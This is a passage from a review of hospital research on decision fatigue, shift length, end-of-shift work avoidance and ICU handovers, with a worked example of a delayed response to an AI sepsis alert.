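A hospital could separate tiredness from distrust of alarms by looking at nurses who take on a new patient partway through a shift. In the eighth hour, such a nurse is as tired as anyone else but has had no time to learn that this patient's alarms are usually false. If the nurse responds as slowly to the new patient's alarms as to those of existing patients, tiredness or workload is the more likely cause.

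### Does deciding wear people out?

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions in a row lowers the quality of later ones, because people start to choose whatever takes least effort. It differs from sleepiness, which would affect even a nurse who had sat idle all night. Decision fatigue could affect a well-rested doctor in the afternoon, and a break should relieve it without any sleep. A sleepy nurse might miss an alert altogether, while a nurse with decision fatigue would see it and choose the easiest response, perhaps dismissing it or calling the doctor about everything.

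*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for decision fatigue before testing it. In the best-known study, judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. In another, doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in the day. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day session and about 20% of the last. A plausible explanation is that hard decisions take mental effort, prolonged effort is unpleasant, and people then try to exert less.

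In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) analysed two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave at 12.4% of visits at 08:00 and at 8.0% by 16:00. Over the same hours, referrals to an emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. The researchers also examined antibiotics for colds and X-rays for back pain, because earlier work had tied these decisions to decision fatigue, but found no consistent trend in either.

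Gutman and colleagues interpret the results as decision fatigue, but the mix of patients may have changed during the day. A soldier who wakes up feverish is likely to go to the clinic first thing, which alone would raise sick leave in the morning. It is also unclear whether fatigue should lead to more sick leave or less. Gutman and colleagues treat refusing sick leave as the easy choice because it suits the army. If sick leave had risen during the day, someone could still have blamed fatigue by arguing that a sick note is the quickest way to end an appointment.

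Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid both problems. They used records from a Swedish telephone advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). They fixed their predictions and analysis, and the journal accepted the plan, before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

They predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent. They based this on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the mental effort it takes. In the theory's standard form, the chance that a nurse picks rating *i* is proportional to *p*ᵢ × exp(*v*ᵢ/λ). Here *p*ᵢ reflects how likely the nurse is to pick that rating before hearing the details, *v*ᵢ is how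 well it suits this caller, and λ is how much effort it takes to find out more. As tiredness raises λ, the second factor approaches 1 for every rating, so the choice depends more and more on habit.

The main comparison was between nurses working at the same time on weekdays from 13:00 to 17:00, when some were near the end of a morning shift and others had just started. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The service gave both groups calls from the same queue in a more or less random order, so neither the time of day nor the mix of callers could explain a difference. A second comparison was between calls just before a break and calls just after it.

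The two groups made very similar decisions. In the overlap, the odds of choosing the usual rating were 7% higher for the morning nurses, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. The morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.07 of a point higher on the five-level scale. Around breaks, both differences were in the opposite direction from the predictions.

Andersson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no difference as under the predicted effect. These ratios are less decisive than they sound, because the calculation allowed for effects as large as ten points on a scale that runs from 0 to 4, and a hypothesis that covers such a wide range will fit worse than "no difference" whenever the true effect is small. The estimates are a better guide. For urgency, the largest effect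 within the interval was about a tenth of a standard deviation, half the size that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. The samples behind these estimates were also much smaller than 231,076, with 9,648 calls in the overlap test of urgency.

The same records show how easily a study can mistake other changes over the day for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the top rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. The people who call late at night differ from those who call in the morning, and ordinary clinics are closed at midnight, so the rise could occur without growing fatigue.

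This is the strongest test so far for a working day of ordinary length, and its results make it unlikely that making decisions has a large, general effect on later ones. It provides little evidence about the eleventh hour of a night shift, because the tired nurses had worked for only 6.5 hours and the main comparison took place in the afternoon. The nurses also had software to guide their questions, which may have protected their judgement.

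### Counting decisions in intensive care

In *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in an ICU. A medical student who had worked as an ICU nurse followed five doctors (two residents and three consultants) through 38 twelve-hour day shifts on a surgical unit in Regensburg, Germany. He logged 17,953 clinical decisions, or about 472 a shift, one every minute and a half. Nine in ten were small, such as stopping a routine drug. Each alert adds another decision, about how to respond to it.

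The doctors filled in questionnaires on decision fatigue, sleepiness and mood in the morning, at midday and at the end of the shift. On average, the scores hardly changed between morning and evening, but evening decision fatigue was higher after busier shifts. One extra decision every ten minutes, or 72 over twelve hours, was associated with a score 2.1 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50.

Doctors were in a better mood after shifts in which their decisions were more clustered, and in the worst mood after quiet, evenly paced ones. The researchers measured this clustering, or burstiness, as *B* = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ), where μ is the mean number of decisions per five-minute period and σ is the standard deviation. A value of −1 means a perfectly even pace, and values near +1 mean that decisions come in dense clusters. After each shift, the doctors also worked through a written case. Those who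 had faced more interruptions were less certain of their answers, but neither workload nor the type of shift clearly changed the answers themselves.

The study can't show much because it followed only five doctors, and about 92% of the variation in their decision-fatigue scores came from lasting differences between them. One consultant averaged 30.6 in the evening and another 10.8. The findings on workload and fatigue therefore rest on the small remainder. The finding about quiet shifts is particularly weak because it comes from only five shifts, and one consultant probably worked most of them. The average mood score on those shifts was 22.6 (higher is worse), and that consultant averaged 28.8 overall, while the other four doctors each averaged below zero.

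The study also did not record how ill the patients were, how many staff were on duty or how the doctors had slept. The written cases had no right answers, so the study could not measure whether tired doctors made worse decisions. Hieber and colleagues cite a review which found that only about a quarter of hospital studies judged decisions against a set standard, and another in which 45% of studies of healthcare professionals found significant decision fatigue.

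Sleepiness is therefore a better-supported concern than decision fatigue when planning night-time alerts. Decision fatigue may exist in intensive care, but there is no good evidence yet that it changes how staff respond to an alert.

### Shorter shifts for residents

Two randomised trials in intensive care have tested whether shorter hours reduce errors. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns (doctors in their first year of training) in two adult units at a Boston hospital. Interns on the traditional schedule worked shifts of 24 hours or more every third night, while the alternative had a longest shift of about 16 hours and four interns sharing the work of three.

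Observers followed the interns and recorded serious errors, meaning those that harmed a patient or could well have done so. Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter shifts. Serious diagnostic errors fell from 18.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days. A commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) cites the trial as evidence that extended hours increase serious errors.

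Sixteen years later, a larger trial called ROSTERS got the opposite result (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). Six paediatric ICUs in the United States each used two schedules in random order, one that included shifts of 24 hours or more and one that limited shifts to 16 hours. Residents slept more on the 16-hour schedule but made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79 on the schedule with longer shifts. Errors across the whole unit, including those by other staff, were also higher on the 16-hour schedule.

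The most likely explanation is workload. Residents looked after 8.8 patients each on average with the shorter shifts and 6.7 with the longer ones. If three residents share 20 patients by day, each has about seven. Moving one of them to a separate night shift leaves the other two with ten each. The Boston study had avoided this by adding a fourth intern. In ROSTERS, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors after adjustment for the number of patients per resident.

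Results also varied by unit, with errors rising in three, staying about the same in two and falling in one. The adjustment for workload is weaker evidence than the main result, because the schedules changed the workload and the trial did not randomise it separately. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, which may cause errors too. The trial shows that this change of schedule made care less safe with the staff those hospitals had, but it does not show that tiredness is harmless. A rested resident with ten patients may still be slower to reach an alert than a tired one with seven, much as the Philadelphia nurses took three times as long when they had more than one patient.

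### What else is different at night

Hospitals have fewer senior doctors on site at night, and they differ from the daytime in other ways that can affect a response:

- Scans, some laboratory tests, pharmacists and physiotherapists may be available only on call.
- Patients who arrive at night are more often emergencies, because planned operations happen by day.
- The people on duty may be different. On the Swedish advice line, a largely separate group of nurses worked the nights, so a comparison of night with day would also have compared different people.

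The surveys of missed care by shift have a similar problem because they don't measure how much work was due at night. The studies of tiredness deal with this problem in different ways, but none accounts for all of these differences.

| Study | Nights included? | What it held constant or adjusted for | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video study, Philadelphia (2017) | Some recordings | Patients per nurse, nurse's experience, type of alarm | Familiarity with the patient's alarms |
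| Maltese and colleagues | Tests after a night shift | The doctor, by testing each one twice | Effect on patient care |
| Andersson and colleagues | Not in the main comparison | Time of day and mix of callers | Shifts longer than about seven hours |
| Hieber and colleagues | No | Lasting differences between doctors | Severity of illness, staffing, sleep |
| Boston trial (2004) | Yes | Unit | Extra intern on the shorter schedule |
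| ROSTERS (2020) | Yes | Unit; patients per resident in a secondary analysis | Number of handovers |

Kerlin, Small and colleagues tested the effect of senior cover at night in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (2013), which randomised blocks of seven nights in a Philadelphia ICU. In some blocks an intensivist stayed in the hospital overnight, and in the others the residents could phone the daytime intensivist. Among 1,598 patients, having the intensivist on site did not shorten the stay in intensive care or reduce deaths. Residents were there every night and could always reach an intensivist, so the result may not hold for a hospital where a nurse with a worrying alert has trouble reaching any doctor.

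## What happens to unfinished work as the end of a shift approaches?

A nurse who can reach a doctor at any hour may still run out of time. Suppose an alert arrives at 06:15 and the nurse goes home at 07:00. Examining the patient, taking blood and waiting for the result will probably take more than 45 minutes. The nurse could do a quicker check or avoid starting one, perhaps by dismissing the alert. The nurse could also leave the work for the day shift or pass it to another team, such as the doctors on duty or the rapid response team.

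Researchers have measured these choices mostly in emergency departments, where computers record when each doctor takes on each patient. Doctors there often work staggered shifts, so at any hour one may be about to leave while another has just arrived. This helps researchers separate the time left in a shift from the time of day. None of the studies of how doctors choose patients, order tests or decide on admissions took place in an ICU.

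### Taking fewer patients and hurrying the last ones

Chan (2018), in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, found that emergency doctors accepted fewer new patients as their shifts ended. They also spent less time on the late patients they did accept, and those patients' care cost more. The cost can rise because doctors can use tests and hospital beds in place of their own time. A doctor with three hours left can give a drug, wait, and look at the patient again, but with 40 minutes left, the same doctor might order several tests at once or admit the patient to a ward where other staff can observe them.

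Whether doctors left new patients to a colleague or rushed their care depended on how long their shifts overlapped. With a long overlap, a departing doctor can leave new patients to the colleague. With a short one, the doctor has to take them and then rush. Chan estimates that, within an hour of their usual finishing time, doctors were willing to use hospital resources worth more than six times their market wage to protect their free time. For a doctor paid a hypothetical $150 an hour, that would mean over $900 of extra tests and admissions to leave an hour earlier.

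Chan nevertheless concludes that doctors turned away about the right number of patients, given that a hospital can't stop them from wanting to go home. Economists call such an outcome "second-best". If doctors had to accept patients until the last minute, more care would be rushed. Similarly, a hospital that insists on a response to a late alert before 07:00 could get a worse check than the day nurse would have done at 07:30.

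The approaching end of a shift seems to have a small effect on admissions. Tyler, Fossa and colleagues (2020), in *Later emergency provider shift hour is associated with increased risk of admission*, analysed 294,031 visits to the emergency department of a large academic hospital. Doctors admitted 43% of the patients they first saw in the last hour of a shift and 39% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, urgency and time of day, the chance of admission was 3% higher in the last hour, which would raise 39% to about 40%. The estimated increase for patients with minor problems was much larger, at 62%, but so uncertain that it could be due to chance.

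In that department, only 5,977 patients, or 2% of the total, first saw their doctor in the last hour of the shift. The data run to a ninth hour, so at an even pace about a tenth of patients would have been seen in the last one. Most doctors had evidently stopped taking new patients by then, by choice or by local arrangement.

Doctors near the end of a shift also take different patients. Chang and Obermeyer (2020), in *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, studied 294,915 visits to an urban teaching hospital where 62 senior doctors picked their own patients from an on-screen list. The list showed each patient's age, sex, main complaint and urgency, rated by a triage nurse from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Chang and Obermeyer compared the first five patients each doctor saw with the 21st and later.

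The patients doctors took late in a shift were five years younger on average and had fewer other illnesses. Their odds of being in one of the two most urgent groups were about half those of early patients. If 35 of every 100 early patients were that urgent, about 21 of every 100 late ones would be. Early in a shift, doctors took more patients with vague problems such as fainting or general weakness, which can take hours to explain, and later they took more with cuts and skin complaints.

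The comparison may overstate the change, because doctors saw 19 patients a shift on average and were more likely to reach a 21st on a shift full of quick, simple cases. But doctors did choose their patients when they could, since the differences between doctors in the patients they saw largely disappeared between midnight and 07:00, when a single doctor had to see everyone. Chang and Obermeyer report this check only for differences between doctors, not for the change over a shift.

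When a doctor nearing the end of a shift leaves a very ill patient for someone else, the patient may be better off, as long as a colleague with more time takes over promptly. In an ICU with one resident overnight, no such colleague is available until the day team arrives.

Staff can also avoid new work by holding on to old work. In a separate study, Chan found that emergency doctors prolonged their patients' stays when they expected more work to come, which he calls "foot-dragging". They did this less when doctors who worked together divided patients among themselves, because they knew more about what their colleagues were doing. A nurse or doctor with a long list of open tasks at 06:15 may therefore still have had time for another one.

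### Fewer tests or more?

A computer at an emergency department in Arizona assigns each arriving patient to the next doctor in rotation, so doctors can't choose their patients. In *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department*, Martini, Monas and Hodgson (2026) analysed the department's records from 2019 to 2024, covering 287,925 visits and 77 doctors. Doctors ordered fewer scans as they worked through their list, after adjustment for age, urgency, complaint and other factors. Use of computed tomography (CT, a detailed X-ray scan) with contrast dye fell the most, from 21.8% of first patients to 19.6% of 17th patients. Use of CT without contrast did not change.

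A contrast scan takes longer because the patient needs a line into a vein and a blood test of kidney function. If a doctor orders one shortly before leaving, someone else has to read the result and act on it. Martini and colleagues suggest that doctors may hold back from ordering one to avoid burdening a colleague, or because the colleague may not know why the scan mattered. But doctors are also busier on their 15th patient than on their second, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of workload from reluctance to hand over pending results.

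The fall in contrast scans was also small. Doctors there saw seven patients a shift on average, so shifts rarely reached a 17th patient. Over a seven-patient shift, the same trend would lower the rate of contrast scans by less than one percentage point.

A children's emergency department in Milan showed the opposite pattern. In *Impact of time-of-shift on diagnostic service requests in a pediatric emergency department*, Perrone, Deda and colleagues (2025) examined 5,370 visits on weekends and public holidays in 2022, when the doctors worked 12-hour shifts. After adjustment for urgency and the number of patients, the odds that a doctor requested a blood test, X-ray, CT scan or specialist's opinion were 14% higher in the last four hours of a shift than in the first eight, and 20% higher on day shifts alone. Perrone and colleagues suspect that tired doctors used tests to make up for weaker judgement,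 but they did not measure fatigue.

Their figures for nights show the opposite pattern. They don't report nights separately, but subtracting the day-shift visits from the total leaves 2,315 night visits. Doctors asked for a test or opinion in 640 of the 2,063 visits in the first eight hours (31%) and in 59 of the 252 in the last four (23%). These figures are unadjusted, and children who come in at 05:00 may differ from those who come in at 21:00. But the fall doesn't fit decision fatigue, which should raise requests at least as much at the end of a night as at the end of a day.

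The pattern also varies between doctors. Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg (2021), in *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 doctors in outpatient clinics in New Jersey. Sixteen ordered more tests per patient in the first hour. The difference between the two hours was statistically significant for only four doctors, one of whom ordered more tests in the last hour, about 22 per patient compared with 15 in the first.

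| Study | Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martini and colleagues | Contrast CT, 1st and 17th patient | 21.8% | 19.6% |
| Perrone and colleagues, day shifts | Any test or specialist opinion, first 8 and last 4 hours | 30% | 35% |
| Perrone and colleagues, night shifts | Same | 31% | 23% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Doctors whose average number of tests was higher in that hour | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

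The studies probably disagree partly because they counted different things. The Arizona doctors cut back most on a slow scan whose result might arrive after they had left. The Milan total included specialist opinions, which were the most common request. Asking a specialist passes on part of the decision, so a rise in these requests could be a kind of offloading. Local custom may also matter. Martini and colleagues think doctors would be less reluctant to order late scans in a hospital where handing over pending results is routine.

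Patients also change with the time of day, and the analysis did not adjust for this. The last four hours of a Milan day shift ran from 16:30 to 20:30. A clinic doctor has no colleague to take over in the evening but can ask a patient to come back next week.

Most earlier studies found that emergency doctors order more scans when they or their departments are busy. Martini and colleagues suggest their own results differ partly because much of that work measured crowding across a whole department rather than the load on each doctor.

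There is no sound basis here for predicting whether staff will order more or fewer tests after an alert late in a shift. How long a test takes and how the unit usually handles pending results are likely to matter more than the hour. A blood gas test, which can give a result at the bedside within minutes, should be affected less than a scan that takes the patient off the unit.

### Leaving work for the next shift

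Nurses can leave a task for the next shift more easily than an emergency doctor can, because their patients usually stay on the unit. Moradi, Rezaei and Masoudi Alavi (2024), in *Delegating care as a double-edged sword for quality of nursing care*, interviewed 12 nurses in the Iranian city of Kashan about delegating care. Two worked in intensive care and one in a coronary care unit. The tasks the nurses left for the next shift included changing dressings and giving medication.

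One of the ICU nurses said that care can be left unfinished without anyone choosing it, as when a patient goes for dialysis, an ultrasound or an X-ray and comes back too late in the shift for nurses to give the rest. A nurse on an eye and throat surgery ward said that a hectic shift with a very ill patient forced her to pass tasks on to the next nurses, which delayed the care and put extra pressure on them.

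The other ICU nurse described receiving such work. A very sick patient arrives with some care undone, and "now you've to deal with the unfinished care from the previous shift". This adds to the nurse's own duties and makes them hard to complete. The nurse may then have to leave something for the following shift, so a single busy afternoon can delay care until the next morning.

The 12 interviews by Moradi and colleagues can show how nurses come to leave work unfinished, but not how often they do. The nurses spoke both as people who leave tasks unfinished and as people who take them over, which makes their accounts more credible than if they had only complained about others. Several also gave examples that reflected badly on themselves. An emergency nurse admitted forgetting tasks that a colleague had passed on, including a call to arrange an ultrasound scan.

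The effect of leaving a task also depends on who takes it over. In British hospitals, a small and fairly junior team provides most care outside 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, about three-quarters of the week, according to *A survey-based cross-sectional study of doctors’ expectations and experiences of non-technical skills*. That team covers both new emergencies and patients across the wards. A task left at 17:00 therefore goes to fewer, less experienced people, while one left at 07:00 goes to a larger team with senior doctors and the full range of tests available.

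This makes it more reasonable to postpone a doubtful alert at dawn than at dusk, if the patient can safely wait. But the day team is not free at once. In the Dutch ICU with the published timetable, the doctors' long round did not start until 11:30. A nurse who leaves an alert for "the morning" without naming a person or a time could easily be leaving it until noon.

Whether the night nurse mentions the task at handover also matters. A night nurse who says "I haven't examined bed 4 since the 06:15 alert" tells the day nurse that the examination still needs doing. Otherwise, the day nurse may see an old alert on the screen and assume that someone has dealt with it.

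### Passing patients to another team

The University of Michigan's hospital has a small ICU beside its emergency department. Emergency doctors start a patient's treatment and can then ask the ICU's team to take over. In *Emergency Department-based Intensive Care Unit Use Peaks Near Emergency Department Shift Turnover*, Haas, Puls and colleagues (2020) counted 5,308 of these requests among 160,198 visits over 2016 and 2017.

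The emergency doctors changed shift at 07:00, 15:00 and 23:00. Over the two years, requests averaged 221 for each hour of the day, but there were 372 in the hour around 23:00 and 365 in the hour around 15:00. The hour after the morning change had the fewest, with 88. Fewer patients were arriving by late evening, so an increase in arrivals doesn't explain the 23:00 peak.

Haas and colleagues think that departing doctors preferred to send very ill patients to the ICU rather than hand them over to the next emergency doctor. They also point out that ICU requests were made sooner for patients who arrived shortly before a shift change. The median wait for a request was 135 minutes for arrivals between 21:31 and 22:30, and 179 minutes for arrivals between 23:31 and 00:30.

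The timing of those requests doesn't quite fit this explanation. For a patient who arrives at 22:00, a request 135 minutes later comes at 00:15, more than an hour after the shift ended. Either the first doctor stayed late to arrange it, or the incoming doctor saw the patient afresh and asked for the ICU. The peaks around the shift change are better evidence of offloading, but Haas and colleagues counted them over hours that include the first 30 minutes of the new shift. They could not adjust for how ill the patients were or how many ICU beds were free, and they did not measure patient outcomes.

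In hospital slang, to "turf" a patient is to transfer someone unwanted to another team. Samuel Shem's 1978 novel *The House of God* made the term famous. It implies that the sender is avoiding responsibility. The receiving team may see a transfer as turfing when the sender sees it as a proper referral, so a count of "turfs" depends on whom the researcher asks.

In *Clinician-Reported Consequences and Patient Outcomes in Disputed Emergency Department Admission Referrals*, Kayani, Azam and Emam (2026) reviewed 24 studies from ten countries on the opposite move, in which a hospital team disputes, declines or delays an admission requested by emergency doctors. Clinicians blamed these disputes on uncertain diagnoses, workload, lack of beds, unclear rules about which team must accept the patient, the timing of the referral and rivalry between specialties. Most of the evidence came from what clinicians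 reported, not from patients' records.

Only one study, an audit of 109 refused referrals at an Australian hospital, reported what happened to the patients after a team refused them. The hospital eventually admitted 97 of them (89%), 66 under the team that the emergency doctors had contacted first. The more teams became involved, the longer the patient stayed in the emergency department. So in most of these cases, the dispute delayed admission but didn't prevent it. The audit covered only refusals, so it can't show how long similar patients waited when the first team accepted them.

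In each of two surveys, 29% of doctors reported harm or a near miss. In one survey the events happened after patients left the emergency department, and in the other they were linked to handover. Both figures are the share of doctors who recalled at least one such event, so they are a poor guide to the risk to each patient.

*Waiting management at the emergency department* describes "circle referrals", in which each department reduces its own workload by referring a patient to the next. They happen at busy hours, when a patient has symptoms that belong to several specialties. Staff called these patients "Old maids", after the card that nobody wants to be left holding, and nobody watched them safely while they waited. An alert about such a patient would be especially easy to miss, since each team could reasonably think another was in charge.

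### Passing tasks between roles

The nurses in Kashan also passed tasks to assistants, nursing students and patients' families when the unit was busy. Assistants recorded heart tracings and gave tube feeds. Some students gave drugs without supervision. Relatives turned patients in bed, and a nursing supervisor said some nurses told them to disconnect and reconnect the monitor. If a relative reconnects a lead badly, the monitor may sound false alarms or miss a real change.

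The nurses said they passed this work on because they had too much to do, and several admitted it was not ideal. They also had trouble checking the results. One said she would ask a colleague about a task and learn that the colleague had forgotten it.

Doctors' work can shift to nurses without anyone asking them to take it on. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies for Sustaining the Hospital-Wide “One Bed” Model* (2026) describes a Chinese hospital that put patients in any free bed, on any ward. Their doctors often stayed with their own specialty and its routines, so nurses on the receiving ward phoned the specialist, sought clarification and handled the uncertainty while they waited for a decision. A nurse with a worrying alert about such a patient would first have to find out which doctor to call, and at night that doctor may be covering several wards.

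### Why staff do it

Hospital records show when work moved but seldom why, so most of these studies leave several possible motives open. Chang and Obermeyer suggest that doctors may choose simpler patients late in a shift to make the handover easier, to leave on time, or because they are mentally tired.

Lack of time is the simplest explanation, and a sufficient one for the ICU patient who comes back late from dialysis. It would also explain why the Arizona doctors ordered fewer slow scans but just as many quick ones. However, CT without contrast, a quick scan, is also the usual one for a suspected stroke or head injury, and a doctor would order it at any hour. The Arizona figures can't show whether doctors kept ordering it because it was quick or because it was vital.

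Courtesy to the next shift can help or harm the patient. A nurse who stays 20 minutes to finish a dressing spares a colleague the task, and the patient gets the care on time. A doctor who delays ordering a scan so that the next doctor won't have to chase the result also means well, but the patient waits longer. The next doctor might well have preferred to find the scan already done.

Staff may also doubt that the handover will tell the next person everything they need to know. Haas and colleagues had expected emergency doctors to send very ill patients to the ICU for this reason, since a poor handover can delay care or cause errors. This is a sound reason when the handover really is poor and the patient needs intensive care anyway, but not when the patient could have gone home.

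Chan provides the best evidence for self-interest near the end of a shift. Doctors' behaviour changed with the overlap between shifts, whereas tiredness alone should have the same effect whether or not a colleague is there to take patients. This suggests that doctors were choosing to act differently, though not necessarily for selfish reasons. A doctor might admit a patient at the end of a shift because it seems safer than a rushed discharge. Wanting to leave on time is not negligent either, since a night nurse who stays until 08:00 and returns at 19:00 loses an hour of sleep.

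Interviews reveal motives more directly, but people tend to give the more respectable ones. The nurses in Kashan cited workload, staff shortages and lack of time. Those reasons are surely real, but the nurses may also have wanted to get home, which is harder to admit to a researcher.

The right response from a hospital depends on why staff postpone work. Lack of time calls for longer overlaps between shifts or an earlier start on slow tasks. If staff hold back tests out of courtesy to the next shift, senior doctors could say that they would rather inherit a pending result than an untested patient.

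### When passing work on helps the patient

Passing work on helps when the person taking it has more time or skill than the person giving it up. The nurses in Kashan looked for a colleague with fewer tasks, more stable patients or more experience. They said a colleague who was already busy might forget the task. A patient with a worrying alert at 06:15 may well be safer with a rapid response team than with a nurse who has two other patients and 45 minutes left in the shift.

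Calling the ICU before the shift ends also helps when the patient will change hands anyway. Suppose an emergency doctor is treating a patient with septic shock at 22:45. If the doctor calls the ICU directly, only one new team has to learn the case, rather than the two that would if a colleague took over and then called the ICU. In Michigan the ICU team changed shift at 08:00 and 20:00, so a patient who arrived there at 23:00 met a team with nine hours left. At 07:00 the ICU team had only an hour left, and requests didn't peak then, though the quiet in the emergency department at dawn may also explain that.

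The receiving team has to be able to do the work. An infectious-disease nurse in Kashan described patients who needed heart monitoring but came to his ward because they had an infection. He said the nurses there had too many other patients to give them full care.

Finally, someone has to accept the task. A message left with a busy ward clerk, or a note that "doctors are aware", may reassure the sender without giving anyone the task. Until another person agrees to examine the patient, the nurse who received the alert is still responsible for acting on it.

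### Inside intensive care

There is little direct evidence from ICUs. Moradi and colleagues interviewed only two ICU nurses. The emergency doctors in the Michigan study sent patients to an ICU but did not work there. The studies of ICU nurses in Medellín and of the ventilator protocol in the United States describe postponed work at length, but neither linked it to the time left in the shift.

The findings from emergency departments may not apply to ICUs, because an emergency doctor can avoid a handover by admitting the patient or sending them home before leaving. Most ICU patients stay for days and have to be handed over, so ICU staff have less reason to rush to finish a patient's care. But they still have reason not to start a task they would have to hand over half done, such as a breathing test on a ventilated patient at 06:15.

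ICU nurses don't pick patients from a list either, so if they avoid work near the end of a shift, they probably do it by leaving an alert unopened or delaying a phone call until the day doctor arrives. ICU doctors can choose whether to accept a patient from a ward, and they might hesitate over a request at 06:30 much as emergency doctors hesitate over a complex patient.

An ICU could test this with records it already keeps. For each alert that needed a task, it would need to know how long the nurse had left on shift, when the task was done, and whether the outgoing or incoming shift did it. If fewer tasks get done in the last hour and many more just after the change, staff are leaving work that the next shift then does. If the number falls in the last hour and does not rise afterwards, patients are missing the care altogether. The comparison would need nurses whose shifts end at different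 times, because the day doctors also arrive at around 07:00 and their arrival could affect when tasks get done.

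## What is lost, delayed or caught at handover?

The day shift relies on the handover to learn what work the night shift left undone. The handover is meant to transfer both information and responsibility, but one can pass without the other.

### What passes from one shift to the next

Aslanidis, Chytas and colleagues (2012), in *ICU handover*, audited 22 days of handovers in a Greek teaching hospital, where the night doctor reported on 207 patients. Most reports covered breathing (86%) and fluid balance and laboratory results (68%), but only 26% covered significant changes during the last shift, and 32% included a plan for the coming day. The doctors rarely gave the reason for admission except for new patients. The day team already knew why the other patients had been admitted, but it could not have known what had changed overnight, although some patients presumably had no changes to report.

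Handovers took 28 minutes on average, about three minutes per patient, and phone calls, visiting teams and nurses interrupted handovers about three times every two days. In *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* (2017), Perez D'Empaire and Amaral attribute omissions to such distractions, unavailable results and reliance on memory. Information can also change as staff pass it on, for example when a doctor presents an unclear diagnosis as established. If "possible chest infection" at midnight becomes "chest infection" at 07:00, the day team has less reason to consider another cause for a new alert.

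Responsibility for a task is most easily lost in the handover gap, the period around handover when it is unclear who is responsible or when attention to patients drops. Attention can drop because everyone is busy handing over. In the São Paulo ICU described in *Impact of intensive care unit admission during handover on mortality* (Midega, Leite and colleagues, 2021), the doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists all handed over at 07:00 and 19:00, and the doctors usually began preparing half an hour earlier.

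Knowing what to watch for is the hardest thing to hand over. After twelve hours with a patient, a nurse may know that he is usually talkative at 06:00 but is quiet today, and handover forms have no place to record that. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven ICU doctors and nurses in Bristol, England, who said they learned things by looking at a patient from the end of the bed that they could not learn from the computer. They also said that changes of staff slow decisions, because a new doctor wants to get to know the patient first.

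Perez D'Empaire and Amaral recommend a conversation at handover instead of a report, so that the person taking over can question the diagnosis and the plan. The obstacles they list include a hierarchy that discourages questions and a change in the patient's condition just before handover.

### An alert at 06:40

In this invented example, a man in bed 4 of an ICU is recovering from bowel surgery. Each nurse has two patients, the nurses change shift at 07:00, and the doctors' handover starts at 07:45. At 06:40 an AI early-warning system sends an alert that the man is at high risk of sepsis.

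| Time | What happens | Minutes until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 06:40 | The alert reaches the night nurse's phone while she is giving drugs to the patient in bed 5. | 6 |
| 06:46 | She checks the man. He is awake, his heart rate is 104 and his blood pressure is normal. A blood test would mean phoning the doctor, so she marks the alert as seen and finishes her notes. | 14 |
| 07:00 | Handover starts at the desk. She tells the day nurse that bed 4 had an alert but looks fine. | 20 |
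| 07:20 | She goes home. The day nurse goes first to bed 5, where a drug that supports blood pressure is running out. | 25 |
| 07:45 | The day nurse examines the man in bed 4. His heart rate is now 112. | 5 |
| 07:50 | She phones the resident, who is in the doctors' handover and promises to call back. | 30 |
| 08:20 | The resident calls and asks for blood cultures and a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. | 10 |
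| 08:30 | The day nurse takes the blood. | – |

The test comes 110 minutes after the alert, and the nurses' handover accounts for only 20 of those minutes. The longest waits are for the doctor (30 minutes) and for the patient in bed 5 (25 minutes), whose need was more urgent. Each step is defensible, but from 06:46 to 07:45 nobody has the task of finding out whether the man has sepsis. The day nurse takes the fact the night nurse passed on as reassurance.

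If the night nurse had said, "He needs a lactate, and I haven't phoned the doctor," the day nurse might have changed the drug in bed 5 within a few minutes, reached the resident before 07:45 and taken the blood by about 07:40, some 50 minutes earlier. If the unit let nurses take this blood without asking, the night nurse could have done it by 06:56, leaving only the result to hand over.

The delay matters more when the lead time is short. If the man would otherwise become dangerously ill six hours after the alert, the delay uses up almost a third of the time available for treating him early. If the lead time is two hours, the delay uses up nearly all of it.

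### Do patients do worse around shift change?

Midega and colleagues examined whether patients who arrived in the ICU during handover were more likely to die. Of 5,779 adults admitted between 2013 and 2015, 389 arrived during handover (06:30–07:30 or 18:30–19:30). The researchers used 17 characteristics, such as age and severity of illness, to estimate each patient's likelihood of arriving in those hours, called a propensity score. They matched the 389 patients with 777 who had similar scores but arrived at other times.

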